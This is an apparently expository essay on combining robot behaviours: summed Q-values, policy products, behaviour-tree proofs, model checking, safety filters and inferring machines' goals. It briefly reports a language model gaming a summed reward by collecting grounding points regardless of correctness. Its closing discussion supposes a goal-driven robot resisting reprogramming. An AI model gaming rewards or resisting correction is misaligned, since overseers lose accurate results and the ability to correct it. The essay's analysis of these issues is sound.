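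### Two exits and a robot that waits

In 2003 Russell and Zimdars proposed *Q-decomposition*, in which each behaviour sends the arbiter a Q-value for every action, and the arbiter picks the action with the highest sum. But a Q-value includes future rewards, so it depends on an assumption about how the robot's later actions will be chosen.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a robot stands between two exits. One behaviour earns a reward of 1 if the robot leaves by the left exit, and the other earns 1 if it leaves by the right. The run ends when the robot leaves. The discount factor is 0.9, and each behaviour calculates its Q-values assuming it will control the robot from the next step onwards.

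| Action | Left-exit behaviour | Right-exit behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave by the right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.8** |

Each behaviour's score for waiting is 0.9, calculated as if the robot will take that behaviour's exit one step later. The total score for waiting counts both rewards, even though the robot can leave by only one exit. So the robot waits, and because the scores are the same at every step, it keeps waiting and never earns a reward.

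The robot stalls because waiting has the highest score by a wide margin, not because two forces cancel out, so breaking ties at random would not help. With a discount of 0.9, the robot waits even if one exit is worth 1 and the other only 0.12, because 0.9 × 1.12 is slightly more than 1. Adding a behaviour with a minor goal could therefore stop a robot that used to leave at once.

Humphrys's purer rule fails on the same Q-values. Each behaviour loses only 0.1 if the robot waits, while one of them loses 1 if the robot leaves by either exit, so the robot waits. Ordinary W-learning gets the robot out because it considers only the actions that behaviours propose, and neither proposes waiting.

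Each behaviour's Q-values are calculated as if all later actions will be the best ones for that behaviour, but the best actions for different behaviours may be incompatible. For any set of Q-values, the sum of the behaviours' separate maximums is at least as large as the maximum of their sum. Adding the Q-values therefore overestimates the value of states in which the behaviours have different best next actions.

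Laroche and colleagues found the effect in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. They gave each possible fruit position its own behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close.

Lowering the discount to 0.4 made the player almost optimal, since waiting one step now reduced a reward's value by more than half. Laroche and colleagues prove that the robot can't get stuck in this way if it can undo every move, no reward is negative and the discount is at most 1/(*n* - 1), where *n* is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is one third. The proof doesn't cover the game with a discount of 0.4, because 0.4 is above that limit and the ghosts brought penalties.

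But a low discount factor makes the robot short-sighted. At 0.4, a fruit five steps away counts for about 1 per cent of its value, and random noise in the rewards can easily hide it.

### Learning from what the robot does

A better repair is to have each behaviour learn the value of the actions the robot takes. Russell and Zimdars did this with Sarsa, a learning rule that updates a Q-value using the robot's actual next action, even if the behaviour would have chosen a different one. Suppose the arbiter would send the robot out by the left exit at the next step. The left-exit behaviour then scores waiting at 0.9, but the right-exit behaviour scores it at 0 because it will receive no reward. Waiting totals 0.9 and leaving totals 1, so the robot leaves.

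The general argument takes only a few lines. If *f*(*y*) is the action the arbiter takes in the next state *y*, each behaviour learns

*Q*ᵢ(*x*, *a*) = *r*ᵢ + *γQ*ᵢ(*y*, *f*(*y*))

averaged over the possible outcomes. Adding this up over the behaviours gives the same equation for the total Q-value and the total reward. The arbiter always takes the action with the highest total, so the equation becomes

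*Q*(*x*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*y*, *b*)

This is the standard equation for collecting the total reward *r* optimally, and it has only one solution. The behaviours together therefore act like a single learner whose objective is the summed reward. If the rewards are weighted, the same argument shows that the objective is the weighted sum.

Laroche and colleagues prove this only for behaviours that all observe the full state of the world. A fruit behaviour that doesn't observe the ghosts or the other fruit can't predict where the arbiter will send the player next. In Pac-Boy the behaviours observed only part of the state, yet this kind of learning still came close to the best possible play with a discount of 0.9. When rewards were noisy, it also did better than the short-sighted version, even when its own noise had 100 times the variance. These results are encouraging, but they come from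 one game and don't extend the proof to behaviours that observe only part of the state.

### Combining trained policies

Recent work on AI models combines whole *policies*, rules that give each possible response a probability. *PoEM* (2026) starts from policies that developers trained from the same reference policy, each for a different reward and with a penalty for moving away from the reference. If each policy is exactly optimal, the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is

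π ∝ π₀ × Π (πₖ/π₀)^αₖ

where π₀ is the reference policy, πₖ is the policy for reward *k* and αₖ is the weight on that reward. The large Π means that the terms are multiplied together.

Multiplying probabilities can give a different result from averaging them. Suppose the reference policy chooses each of three doorways equally often, and both rewards have a weight of 1.

| Doorway | Policy for directness | Policy for few people | Average | Product |
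|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.35** | 0.29 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | **0.43** |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.35** | 0.29 |

The product favours the compromise, as adding scores would, whereas the average favours the two doorways on which the policies disagree most.

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, so *PoEM* calculates the reward each policy actually represents from how far training raised or lowered the probability of each response. The same precaution makes sense for a robot, because an engineer who adds up the rewards the designers wrote will predict the wrong objective if one behaviour has learned its task poorly.

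*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also trains a policy for each reward, plus one that captures behaviour to avoid, and combines their scores for each token (a word or part of a word). The product formula is exact for complete responses, but it has a weakness much like the one at the two exits when it is applied one token at a time. Each policy's probabilities reflect how that policy would finish the response, but the combination will write the rest.

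Even an exact sum can be the wrong objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose reward added points for correct answers and for grounding, and subtracted points for cost and redundancy. The model could earn the grounding points whether or not its answer was correct. Rewarding grounding only when the answer was correct would fix this, but the reward would no longer be a simple sum of separate parts.

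### When the goals add up

An engineer can treat the weighted sum of the behaviours' goals as the robot's objective if the relevant conditions below hold. For a controller that adds forces:

- Each weight is constant or depends only on the value of that behaviour's own function. The engineer can check this by listing the sensor readings that affect each weight.
- The robot follows the combined command closely, without long delays.

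For a controller that adds learned scores:

- One point means the same for every behaviour, and the arbiter adds the points without stretching them to fit the available options.
- No override or veto replaces the action with the highest total.
- Each behaviour learns from the actions the robot takes, and senses everything that affects the arbiter's later choices.
- The behaviours use the same discount. Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, with a reward of 1 in one room for a behaviour with a discount of 0.9, and a reward of 1.5 in the other for a behaviour with a discount of 0.5. Two steps away, the first room has the higher value, by 0.81 to 0.375. At the doors, the second has the higher value, by 1.5 to 1, so the robot's preference reverses on the way.
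- The designer really wants the sum. If the robot should deliver a parcel only when it is undamaged, separate rewards for speed and for care will pay it for delivering broken parcels quickly.

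## Proving that the combined controller will do something

Even if an engineer knows a robot's objective, the robot may stall, circle or keep turning back and never achieve it. Ruling this out requires proving a *liveness* property, which means that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its goal. This is different from a *safety* property, which means that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting a wall. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced both terms in 1977.

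A log can show that a robot broke a safety property, because a collision happens at a definite moment, but it cannot show that the robot broke a liveness property, because the robot might still reach its goal after the log ends. If the property includes a deadline, such as reaching the goal within ten minutes, a log can show the failure, because the robot has failed if it hasn't arrived by then.

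Proving safety alone can be easy. A robot that never leaves its dock never hits anything.

### A robot that never runs flat and never works

Suppose a robot uses 1 per cent of its full charge per minute, whether it is driving or working. When the charge falls to 20 per cent, a recharge behaviour takes over, drives the robot to its dock and charges it. We can prove that the robot never runs flat if the dock is always less than 20 minutes away, because the robot has 20 minutes of charge left when the behaviour takes over.

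This proof doesn't mention the charge at which the recharge behaviour lets go. Suppose the work site is 15 minutes from the dock.

| Recharging lets go at | What the robot does next | Work per trip | Lowest charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Turns back after 1 minute | None | 19% |
| 35% | Turns back as it reaches the site | None | 5% |
| 50% | Reaches the site and works | 15 minutes | 5% |
| 100% | Reaches the site and works | 65 minutes | 5% |

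If the recharging behaviour releases control at *R* per cent and the site is *d* minutes from the dock, the robot works for *R* - 20 - *d* minutes per trip. With *R* at 100, it can reach any site less than 20 minutes away, work there for at least an hour and return safely. The same safety proof holds with *R* at 21, but the robot then shuttles forever between the dock and a point one minute away.

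The assumption about the dock matters much more in the useful design, though. A robot that leaves at 21 per cent always meets it, because it can't get more than a minute away before turning back. One that leaves at 100 per cent could be 80 minutes away when its charge reaches 20 per cent, unless something keeps it from accepting distant jobs.

### Fixing what the wiring means

An engineer can't prove either property without knowing exactly what the controller does in every case. Trojanek (2013), in *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system*, points out that Brooks introduced the concepts of subsumption informally, without defining their semantics in detail. For example, Brooks didn't specify whether a repeated signal restarts the timer on a suppression.

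That gap can determine whether the recharging robot runs out of charge. Suppose the recharge behaviour sends a command every 40 seconds, and each suppression lasts 60 seconds. If every command restarts the 60 seconds, the recharge behaviour keeps control all the way to the dock. If commands don't restart it, as in the code by Simpson and colleagues, the suppression ends after 60 seconds and the next one starts at 80. During those 20 seconds, the working behaviour can drive the robot back towards the site. The robot then approaches the dock at half speed, so a 15-minute trip takes 30 minutes, and a robot with 20 minutes of charge doesn't reach the dock.

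Brooks's wires could lose messages, so a proof about his network also can't assume that a particular command arrives. Simpson and colleagues instead used channels with reliable delivery, but in their language a sender waits until the receiver takes the message. The engineer must therefore also prove that no two modules can wait for each other forever.

Trojanek turned the wiring diagram into a formal model from which a program generates code. The model has explicit rules. For example, a module can override only modules in its own layer or below, and every override must last longer than zero seconds. A tool can use these rules to reject a badly wired network. The rules don't cover what happens inside the modules, so they are not enough to prove that the robot will do any particular thing.

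### Behaviour trees

Most of the recent proofs concern *behaviour trees*, which game developers devised to control computer characters. A behaviour tree is a branching diagram with behaviours and yes-or-no conditions at the ends of its branches. The program goes through it from the top many times a second, and each pass is called a *tick*. A behaviour returns "running", "success" or "failure". Two kinds of node combine these results:

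- A *sequence* tries its branches from left to right and moves on only when one returns success.
- A *fallback* also goes from left to right, but moves on only when one returns failure.

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, prove that a subsumption controller with fixed priorities is equivalent to a fallback. In their example, the branches from left to right are "stop if overheated", "recharge if needed" and "do other tasks". Each behaviour returns "running" if it needs control and "failure" if it doesn't. The fallback therefore runs the leftmost behaviour that needs control, just as the subsumption controller would.

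The lemma covers only a simplified kind of subsumption, in which each behaviour either needs the whole robot or doesn't, depending only on the current state. Brooks's Pathplan doesn't fit, because it replaces one input to Avoid and leaves Avoid in charge of the motors. The behaviours in the translated tree never return success, so neither does the tree. Colledanchise and Ögren's theorems about reaching a goal concern trees that eventually return success, so they don't apply to the translated controller until someone adds a definition of success.

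Their safety theorem does apply to a robot that works indefinitely. It concerns a sequence in which the first branch guards against some danger and the second does everything else. The whole tree is safe if the first branch keeps the robot out of danger whenever that branch is in control, and takes over early enough that no single step of the second can carry the robot past the safety margin.

They illustrate it with a robot much like the one above. Time advances in steps of 10 seconds, and the robot is never more than 100 units from its dock. Driving home takes one step per unit and uses 0.1 per cent of charge per step, so the trip never uses more than 10 per cent. The guard takes over when the charge falls to 20 per cent and holds the robot at the dock until it is fully charged. They prove that a robot that starts with at least 15 per cent never runs flat. The other behaviours could be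 anything, including a faulty neural network, provided they can't use 5 per cent in one step.

The robot also gets plenty of work done, although the theorem doesn't require it. When the site is 50 units away, the robot spends about 800 steps on its task for every 135 it spends returning and charging.

The guard needs no timer or memory, because it keeps control whenever the robot is at the dock with less than a full charge. As a side effect, a robot whose route passes the dock would stop for a full charge every time.

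Colledanchise and Ögren also give a test for *chattering*, or switching between two behaviours at every step. Chattering does not occur at the boundary between two behaviours if at least one of them moves the robot away from the boundary on the side where that behaviour is active. When the robot is away from the dock and its charge falls to 20 per cent, working and driving home both use charge, so the charge keeps falling past the boundary. At the dock, charging raises the charge and leaving lowers it, so if recharging stopped at 20 per cent, the two behaviours would move the robot back to the boundary from opposite sides.

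### Reaching the goal in a bounded time

For liveness, Colledanchise and Ögren consider behaviours that each prepare the way for another. A humanoid robot might be standing, sitting or lying down. If it can't walk home, it tries to stand up, and if it can't stand up, it first sits up. Each behaviour finishes in a state from which the next can start, so their time limits add up, and the robot gets home within 10 + 4 + 10 = 24 seconds. (The limit for walking is generous. Half a metre at 0.1 metres a second takes 5 seconds, so 19 would do.)

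*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) extends this to whole trees. Each behaviour has an *operating region*, the set of states in which the tree gives it control. Suppose every behaviour moves the robot out of its region within a time *τ*, and an engineer can number the *N* regions so that the robot always moves to a higher-numbered region or to success. The robot then visits each region at most once, so it succeeds within *Nτ*.

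Real robots drop things and have to go back. If each transition goes the right way with probability at least *p*, the expected number of transitions is at most *N*/*p*^*N*, where *N* is the number of regions. With five regions, this bound is about 8.5 transitions when *p* is 0.9 and 160 when *p* is 0.5.

The recharging robot doesn't fit this theorem as it stands, because it keeps switching between work and recharging. *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives a similar condition, that the graph of possible transitions contains no cycle and every path through it ends in success. Suppose the job takes 100 minutes of work at the site and the robot starts each trip fully charged, so that it finishes on its second trip. An engineer can prove this by tracking the work done and treating the first trip, the first recharge and the second trip as separate stages.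 No such list of stages exists for the robot that leaves at 21 per cent, because the work done never increases.

A proof of this kind also covers only certain starting states. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* defines a behaviour's region of attraction as the set of states from which it is sure to succeed, and *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) stresses that success is not guaranteed outside such regions.

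Learned behaviours often break the ordering. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot with one behaviour that drives towards a goal beyond a danger zone and another that drives out of the zone. The first behaviour drove the robot in, the second drove it out, and the cycle repeated. In a more realistic warehouse simulation, a robot had to deliver boxes while avoiding a forklift. Its moving behaviour had learned to get to places quickly, and the robot often dropped the box on the way. It lost its box in 55 per cent of runs and completed 78 per cent of its deliveries.

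The team then trained an estimator to predict which actions would eventually undo a finished step, and barred the behaviours from taking them. Success rose to 93 per cent, and the robot never lost its box. The behaviours had to learn under this restriction from the start. When the team applied it only after training, success fell to 44 per cent, partly because one behaviour had learned to put boxes down only by dropping them.

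Rietz and colleagues used the theorem's restriction but estimated it from data, so their method improved the robot's behaviour without proving that it would meet its conditions. The robot still violated the forklift safety condition in 19 per cent of runs.

### Having a computer check every state

*Model checking* replaces the written proof with a program that searches every state a finite model can reach, and either confirms a property or returns a sequence of events that violates it. If we record the recharging robot's charge in whole per cents, its distance from the dock in whole minutes up to 15, and whether it is working or recharging, the model has 101 × 16 × 2 = 3,232 possible states, which a computer can check almost instantly. The program would confirm that neither design lets the battery run flat. It would also return the short loop in which the robot that leaves at 21 per cent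 gets no work done.

The exact wording of a liveness property matters, because an engineer who checks too weak a property could approve a controller that never reaches its goal. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking behaviour trees, starting with the example of a drone that may move in any direction at each tick. The tool confirms that the drone can always still reach its goal, but refutes the claim that it always eventually does, because it might fly north and south forever.

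They also replaced a drone's route planner with a neural network and checked it on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network took four whole numbers as input, the coordinates of the drone and of its goal, so the tool could run it on all 10,000 combinations and store the answers in a table. One network they tested matched its training data perfectly, and another was right 99.95 per cent of the time. The tool proved that neither ever steered the drone into an obstacle, but only the perfect one always got it to its goal.

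The other network made the drone stop short. Its output depended only on the two positions, so once the drone stopped, the network received the same input at every tick and kept it there. A single wrong output can therefore prevent progress forever, even if it causes no collision.

The tool also found a fault in a drone controller published by other researchers. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical, but the tree contained nodes with memory, which resume an unfinished branch without checking the earlier ones again. If a low-battery warning had already started a navigation behaviour, the tree continued it and skipped the check for a critical battery. The original researchers had checked their tree formally, but not for this fault. The semantics of behaviour trees can still be informal, as subsumption's was in 1986. Two popular software libraries use the name "sequence"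 for nodes that work differently, so Serbinowska and colleagues had to rebuild the tree as closely as they could.

Large behaviour trees used to be very hard to verify. *BehaVerify* treats a whole tick as one step instead of following it node by node, and checked one property of a tree with 2,055 nodes in 2.24 seconds. The node-by-node method reached its five-minute limit at 519 nodes. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a tool that turns any behaviour tree into a formal model that can be checked and can also run the robot, which avoids the risk of proving something about one program and installing another.

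### Continuous quantities and uncertain missions

A real battery's charge changes continuously, and a *hybrid automaton* can model this. It has a finite list of modes, an equation in each mode for how quantities such as charge change, and conditions for switching between modes. The recharging robot's three modes are working, returning and charging. Its charge falls by 1 per cent a minute in the first two and rises in the third. The robot switches from working to returning at 20 per cent charge, from returning to charging when it reaches the dock, and from charging to working at *R*.

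With constant rates like these, a person can work out every cycle on paper. Software cannot always do the same for harder equations. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state. Tools often compute a region certain to contain every reachable state. If that region contains no state with an empty battery, the robot is safe. If it does, the robot may be unsafe or the region may be too large.

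Uncertainty about the surroundings makes the number of states grow much faster. In *Performance Verification for Behavior-Based Robot Missions* (2015), Damian Lyons, Ronald Arkin (who developed motor schemas) and colleagues avoided listing the states. They modelled the behaviours, the robot and its environment as concurrent processes, then calculated how the probability distributions of quantities such as the robot's position change over the mission. This gave them the probability that the mission would meet a stated standard, such as reaching the last waypoint in time. They compared such predictions with the performance of real robots on a mission with several waypoints and an exploration mission.

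A probabilistic guarantee can be much less reassuring than a proof that the robot will never run flat. Suppose the recharging robot uses an average of 1 per cent of its charge a minute, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the variation is independent from minute to minute. Over a 15-minute return the standard deviation is about 1.9 percentage points, so the robot uses up its 5-point margin on roughly one return in 200. Over 100 trips, the chance of running flat at least once is about 39 per cent. If the variation comes from a cold battery that drains faster throughout the trip, the errors don't average out and the risk is higher.

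### Letting a lower priority use the spare directions

*Null-space control* guarantees priority in a different way. The lower-priority task acts only in directions that leave the higher-priority task untouched. In 2008 Gianluca Antonelli, Filippo Arrichiello and Stefano Chiaverini set it out as a method for combining robot behaviours. For two tasks, the command is

*v* = *v*₁ + (*I* - *J*⁺*J*)*v*₂

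Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the velocities that the two tasks command. The matrix *J* describes how the robot's motion affects what the first task controls, *J*⁺ is its pseudoinverse (a kind of inverse that exists even when the matrix isn't square), and *I* is the identity matrix. The expression in brackets removes any part of *v*₂ that would interfere with the first task.

Suppose a robot is at its minimum distance from a post to the east, and its highest-priority task is to keep that distance. The goal behaviour commands 0.6 metres a second east and 0.8 north. The formula removes the eastward part, so the robot moves north at 0.8 metres a second. An ordinary override would also have removed the northward part, and a weighted sum of the two commands could have let the robot drift closer to the post.

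If the goal is directly behind the post, the second command points entirely east, so none of it remains and the robot stops in a local minimum. A second post to the north would also leave nothing of the command, because a robot on a floor has only two independent directions and avoidance would use both. In 2009 Antonelli proved that all the tasks in such a hierarchy reach their targets under certain conditions, roughly that the tasks do not need the same directions. An engineer can check this from the matrices before the robot moves, although the result can depend on where the robot is.

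### Compiling goals into a circuit

*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) starts with goals, instead of starting with behaviours and working out what they achieve together. Its compiler, Gapps, takes a goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. The goal can be to perform an action, achieve a condition or maintain one. Gapps produces a circuit that reacts directly to the sensors, with no planning on the robot. The circuit is a list of conditions, each paired with an action, and the robot carries out the action for the first condition that holds.

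A circuit *weakly* satisfies a goal if every action it selects leads towards that goal. It *strongly* satisfies the goal if it also has an action for every situation. The compiler guarantees only the weak kind. Suppose a robot has separate programs for fetching a hammer and for fetching a saw, and the tools are in different rooms. No action fits both programs, so a circuit that combines them selects no action. The programmer has to add a rule, such as fetching the nearer tool first and holding it while fetching the other.

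For an action to "lead towards" a condition that the robot has to achieve, it only has to be consistent with the condition becoming true eventually. A robot that leaves the dock at 21 per cent charge and turns back at 20 per cent therefore passes on every trip, because turning back is consistent with working later. Rosenschein and Kaelbling acknowledged that their definition might seem too weak, but found it difficult to define progress for every kind of task.

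A deadline helps here too, because Gapps can take the goal of achieving one condition before another occurs and work backwards from it, using a description of what each action does. Suppose the robot must reach the site before its charge falls to 20 per cent. If the 15-minute trip from the dock uses 15 per cent of a full charge, the robot has to leave with more than 35 per cent. The engineer gets the right threshold from the goal if the description of the actions is correct.

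The compiler can also program a robot to give up goals in a stated order. In one example, the robot's goals are, from most to least important, to avoid crashing, get a block into room 3 and not bother people. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it gives up the last goal and asks someone to move the block. It resumes pushing once the block is out of the corner. The order shows which goal the robot will drop, but predicting when requires knowing where the block is. More recent tools apply the same approach to behaviour trees, and Serbinowska and colleagues cite two that create a tree to meet a formal specification.

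### Safety filters

A *safety filter* sits between a controller and the motors. It passes on every safe command and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. In its simplest form, the filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ -*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly *h* may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the robot starts in a safe state, it therefore stays in one. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, set out the assumptions behind this. The engineer needs a correct model of how commands move the robot, and a function *h* for which some permitted command always exists.

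For the recharging robot, *h* could be the charge minus the minutes to the dock minus a reserve of 5, and *α* could be 0.1 per minute.

| *h* | Fastest permitted fall | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 per minute | It may drive straight away from the dock |
| 10 | 1 per minute | It may stay where it is, but not go further away |
| 0 | None | It must drive straight to the dock |

This improves on a fixed threshold of 20 per cent because it accounts for distance. A robot that drove straight off with a full charge would have to start slowing down after 37.5 minutes, so it could never strand itself 80 minutes away.

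At the site 15 minutes from the dock, the filter starts to act when the charge falls to 30 per cent. It makes only the smallest necessary change, so the robot moves slowly at first and takes about 24 minutes to get back, arriving with about 6 per cent. Once the charge rises above 15 per cent, the filter allows the robot to leave again. If the main controller always puts work before charging, the robot will stay near its dock and never reach the site, as in the design that releases control too early.

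*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019) handles the two needs separately. A barrier function keeps the battery from running down. For recharging, the controller has to reduce a *control Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the robot is from a target. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies barrier functions to robots exploring unfamiliar places, where the length of the return path isn't known in advance.

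Filters can also trap a robot at an obstacle. Mestres and colleagues show that a filter can create resting places away from the target. These lie on the edge of the safe region, and changing *h* or *α* doesn't move them. For motion in a plane around an obstacle of limited size, they find an odd number of isolated resting places, so there is at least one. If there is only one, it is a *saddle*, which the robot reaches only from a few exact starting points and leaves at the slightest push. If there are three, two are saddles and the third can trap the robot permanently.

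Training a controller with its safety filter in place can help keep it from getting stuck. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a controller with a filter got stuck at a round obstacle from some starting points, but after this training it reached the target from every starting point tested. The training probably turned the resting place at the obstacle into a saddle instead of removing it, since a simple controller can't avoid having a resting place there.

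Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, studied nearly the simplest possible case, with two state variables, linear equations and a straight boundary. The system switches between two modes, one with the filter idle and one with it active. It always returns to its target without the filter, but with the filter it can oscillate or drift away forever while remaining safe. They worked out exactly when this can happen, which depends on whether motion along the boundary dies out or grows while the filter is active. No choice of *α* changes that, and when the motion grows, *α* affects only which starting points lead back to the target.

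A more thorough solution is to design the main controller so that it never needs correcting. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives such a controller for linear systems and proves that it stays safe and reaches its target. Few robots are linear over their whole range of movement, so this is not yet a general method.

### Where the real robot differs from the proof

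Every proof about the recharging robot assumes that the charge gauge is right. If it reads 5 points too high, the recharge behaviour takes over when the true charge is 15 per cent, and a robot 15 minutes away arrives with an empty battery. A worn battery that loses 1.4 per cent a minute lasts only about 14 minutes from the takeover. A stack of boxes in a corridor can lengthen the return from 15 minutes to 25, and another robot may be using the dock. Taking over at 30 per cent would allow for any one of these faults except the occupied dock, but the robot would work 10 minutes less per trip.

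Model checking relies on similar assumptions about time. In *BehaVerify*, nothing outside the tree changes during a tick, and every node responds instantly. This is reasonable if little changes around the robot during a tick, but less so if one node runs a slow camera program.

Learned modules are easiest to include in a proof that doesn't depend on what they do. Colledanchise and Ögren's guard keeps the battery from running flat whatever the working behaviour has learned, as long as that behaviour can't use too much charge in one step. But proving that the robot finishes its work requires knowing how the learned module behaves. Serbinowska and colleagues could tabulate the outputs of a network that takes four small whole numbers as input, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to tabulate. Their tool can represent a network as equations instead,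 although they didn't test this in their experiments.

The same tool can generate a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks for violations of a property while the robot runs. A monitor proves nothing in advance, but it can catch faults that come from a wrong model. On the recharging robot, it could raise an alarm after two visits to the dock with no work in between, whether the cause was a badly chosen threshold, a worn battery or a blocked corridor.

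## Inferring goals from what the robot does

A runtime monitor can check only for failures that an engineer has already described. When nobody has the wiring diagram, or the network is too complex to trace, the engineer has to infer the robot's goals by watching it.

We can check an onlooker's guesses about Brooks's first robot against its wiring. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* reports that two people could herd the robot with only level 0 running, even between rows of disk drives. An onlooker who saw it back away from every visitor might say that it wanted to be alone.

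| Situation | What "it wants to be alone" predicts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One person walks up | It moves away | It moves away |
| Nobody comes near | It stays put | It stays put |
| Someone puts a large box beside it | It ignores the box | It moves away from the box |
| Two people stand equally close on opposite sides | It slips out sideways | It stays between them |
| Two people walk behind it towards a narrow gap | It avoids the gap, where they could corner it | It goes into the gap |

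Brooks reported the retreat, the waiting and the herding. If nothing else is nearby, the results with the box and with people on opposite sides follow from the wiring, because the sonars can't tell a person from a box and equal pushes from opposite sides cancel out.

Herding works for a similar reason. In the earlier doorway example, the posts pushed the robot back with a force of 1.43. Two people close together a metre behind it would push it forward with a force of nearly 2, so it would go through.

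The onlooker's description works as long as only people come near the robot and they all come from one side, which could be true for weeks in a large empty hall.

### What the observer adds

Brooks warned, as one of his starting principles, that a robot's complicated behaviour may come from complicated surroundings instead of a complicated controller, and that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes to the robot.

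Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that Brooks later described, are an extreme case. Each car's whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and the car's four infrared sensors detected only whether something was within a set distance. One layer drove the car towards moving objects, and a lower layer stopped it when something was too close ahead, so the car chased things but stopped just short of them. Someone watching might call it curious but shy, although no module was designed to follow at a distance.

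The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had made a similar point in 1984 with imaginary vehicles. One has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and brighter light makes a motor run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle swerves away, so it looks timid. If the wires cross, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up, so it looks aggressive. Braitenberg argued that inventing such a machine is much easier than guessing from its behaviour how it works, because many mechanisms could produce the same movements.

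It can still be reasonable to talk about a machine's goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between the *physical stance*, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, and the *intentional stance*, in which we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In his view, the intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict what the system will do.

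Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples of describing a system by its goal. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a thrown stone because it doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "start heating below 20 degrees" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, by itself only reacts to the board, but it is easiest to describe by its goal of winning because the alternative is a huge list of numbers.

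By Dennett's standard, "it wants to be alone" is a fair description of Brooks's robot when it is in an empty hall, but a poor one when it is among the disk drives.

In 1991 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a different objection to Brooks. He agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount by reacting directly to well-chosen features of its surroundings, but argued that there is a limit to what it can do without concepts, which let it treat very different sights and sounds as signs of the same thing.

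Kirsh's point about what such robots could achieve also affects how we should word their goals. Brooks's robot had nothing that represented people, so "avoids people" credits it with a distinction it couldn't make. Suppose another robot ignored boxes but retreated from a face, a voice behind a door and a name on a visitor list. A description based on any one sensor would fail, and "avoids people" would be the simplest one that worked. The kind of explanation that suits Tom and Jerry may therefore work poorly for more capable machines.

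### The blue-minimizing robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagined a robot that drives forward, scans the scene with its camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Someone watching would probably conclude that its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. On every visit the robot fires at the hologram, without effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits it with a lens that inverts colours, it doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things because they now look blue. Alexander concludes that the robot carries out a behaviour and doesn't maximise or minimise anything. The people who ordered the robot may have wanted to reduce blue, but they gave it only a rule for firing. He also rejects patching the description with exceptions for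 holograms and lenses, which he compares to overfitting a curve.

The hologram alone doesn't prove this, because a hunter who shoots at a decoy still wants a duck. Wei Dai, replying to the essay, proposed a robot that behaves the same way but chooses its actions by their consequences. This robot has a goal, which is a grid with less blue, but a bad model of the world. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells and predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour.

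For a stronger test, Alexander tries to correct the mistake. He gives his robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module how holograms work. The robot keeps firing, because nothing the module learns affects the laser. A hunter who learned about the decoy would stop shooting at it.

Another reader objected that the robot does have a goal in the sense that a thermostat does. In the surroundings it was built for, it acts to keep the number of blue objects at zero. It fails if it meets blue objects that a laser can't destroy, as a thermostat would next to a furnace. Alexander replied that a robot with a real goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, but his robot wouldn't protect its program or its camera.

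That seems too strict if the aim is prediction. A thermostat doesn't resist being turned down, yet its setting predicts the room's temperature very well. The thermostat also suggests a more useful way to find a machine's goal, which is to disturb one thing at a time and see what the machine restores. If we put a candle near the sensor, the rest of the room gets colder while the temperature at the sensor stays the same, which shows that the thermostat was controlling the temperature at the sensor.

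Here is how three descriptions of the blue-shooting robot differ, assuming that a robot with a goal also understands its surroundings and can move freely:

| Test | Wants less blue in the world | Wants to see less blue | Fires at whatever looks blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hologram | Destroys the projector | Turns away when firing fails | Keeps firing at the hologram |
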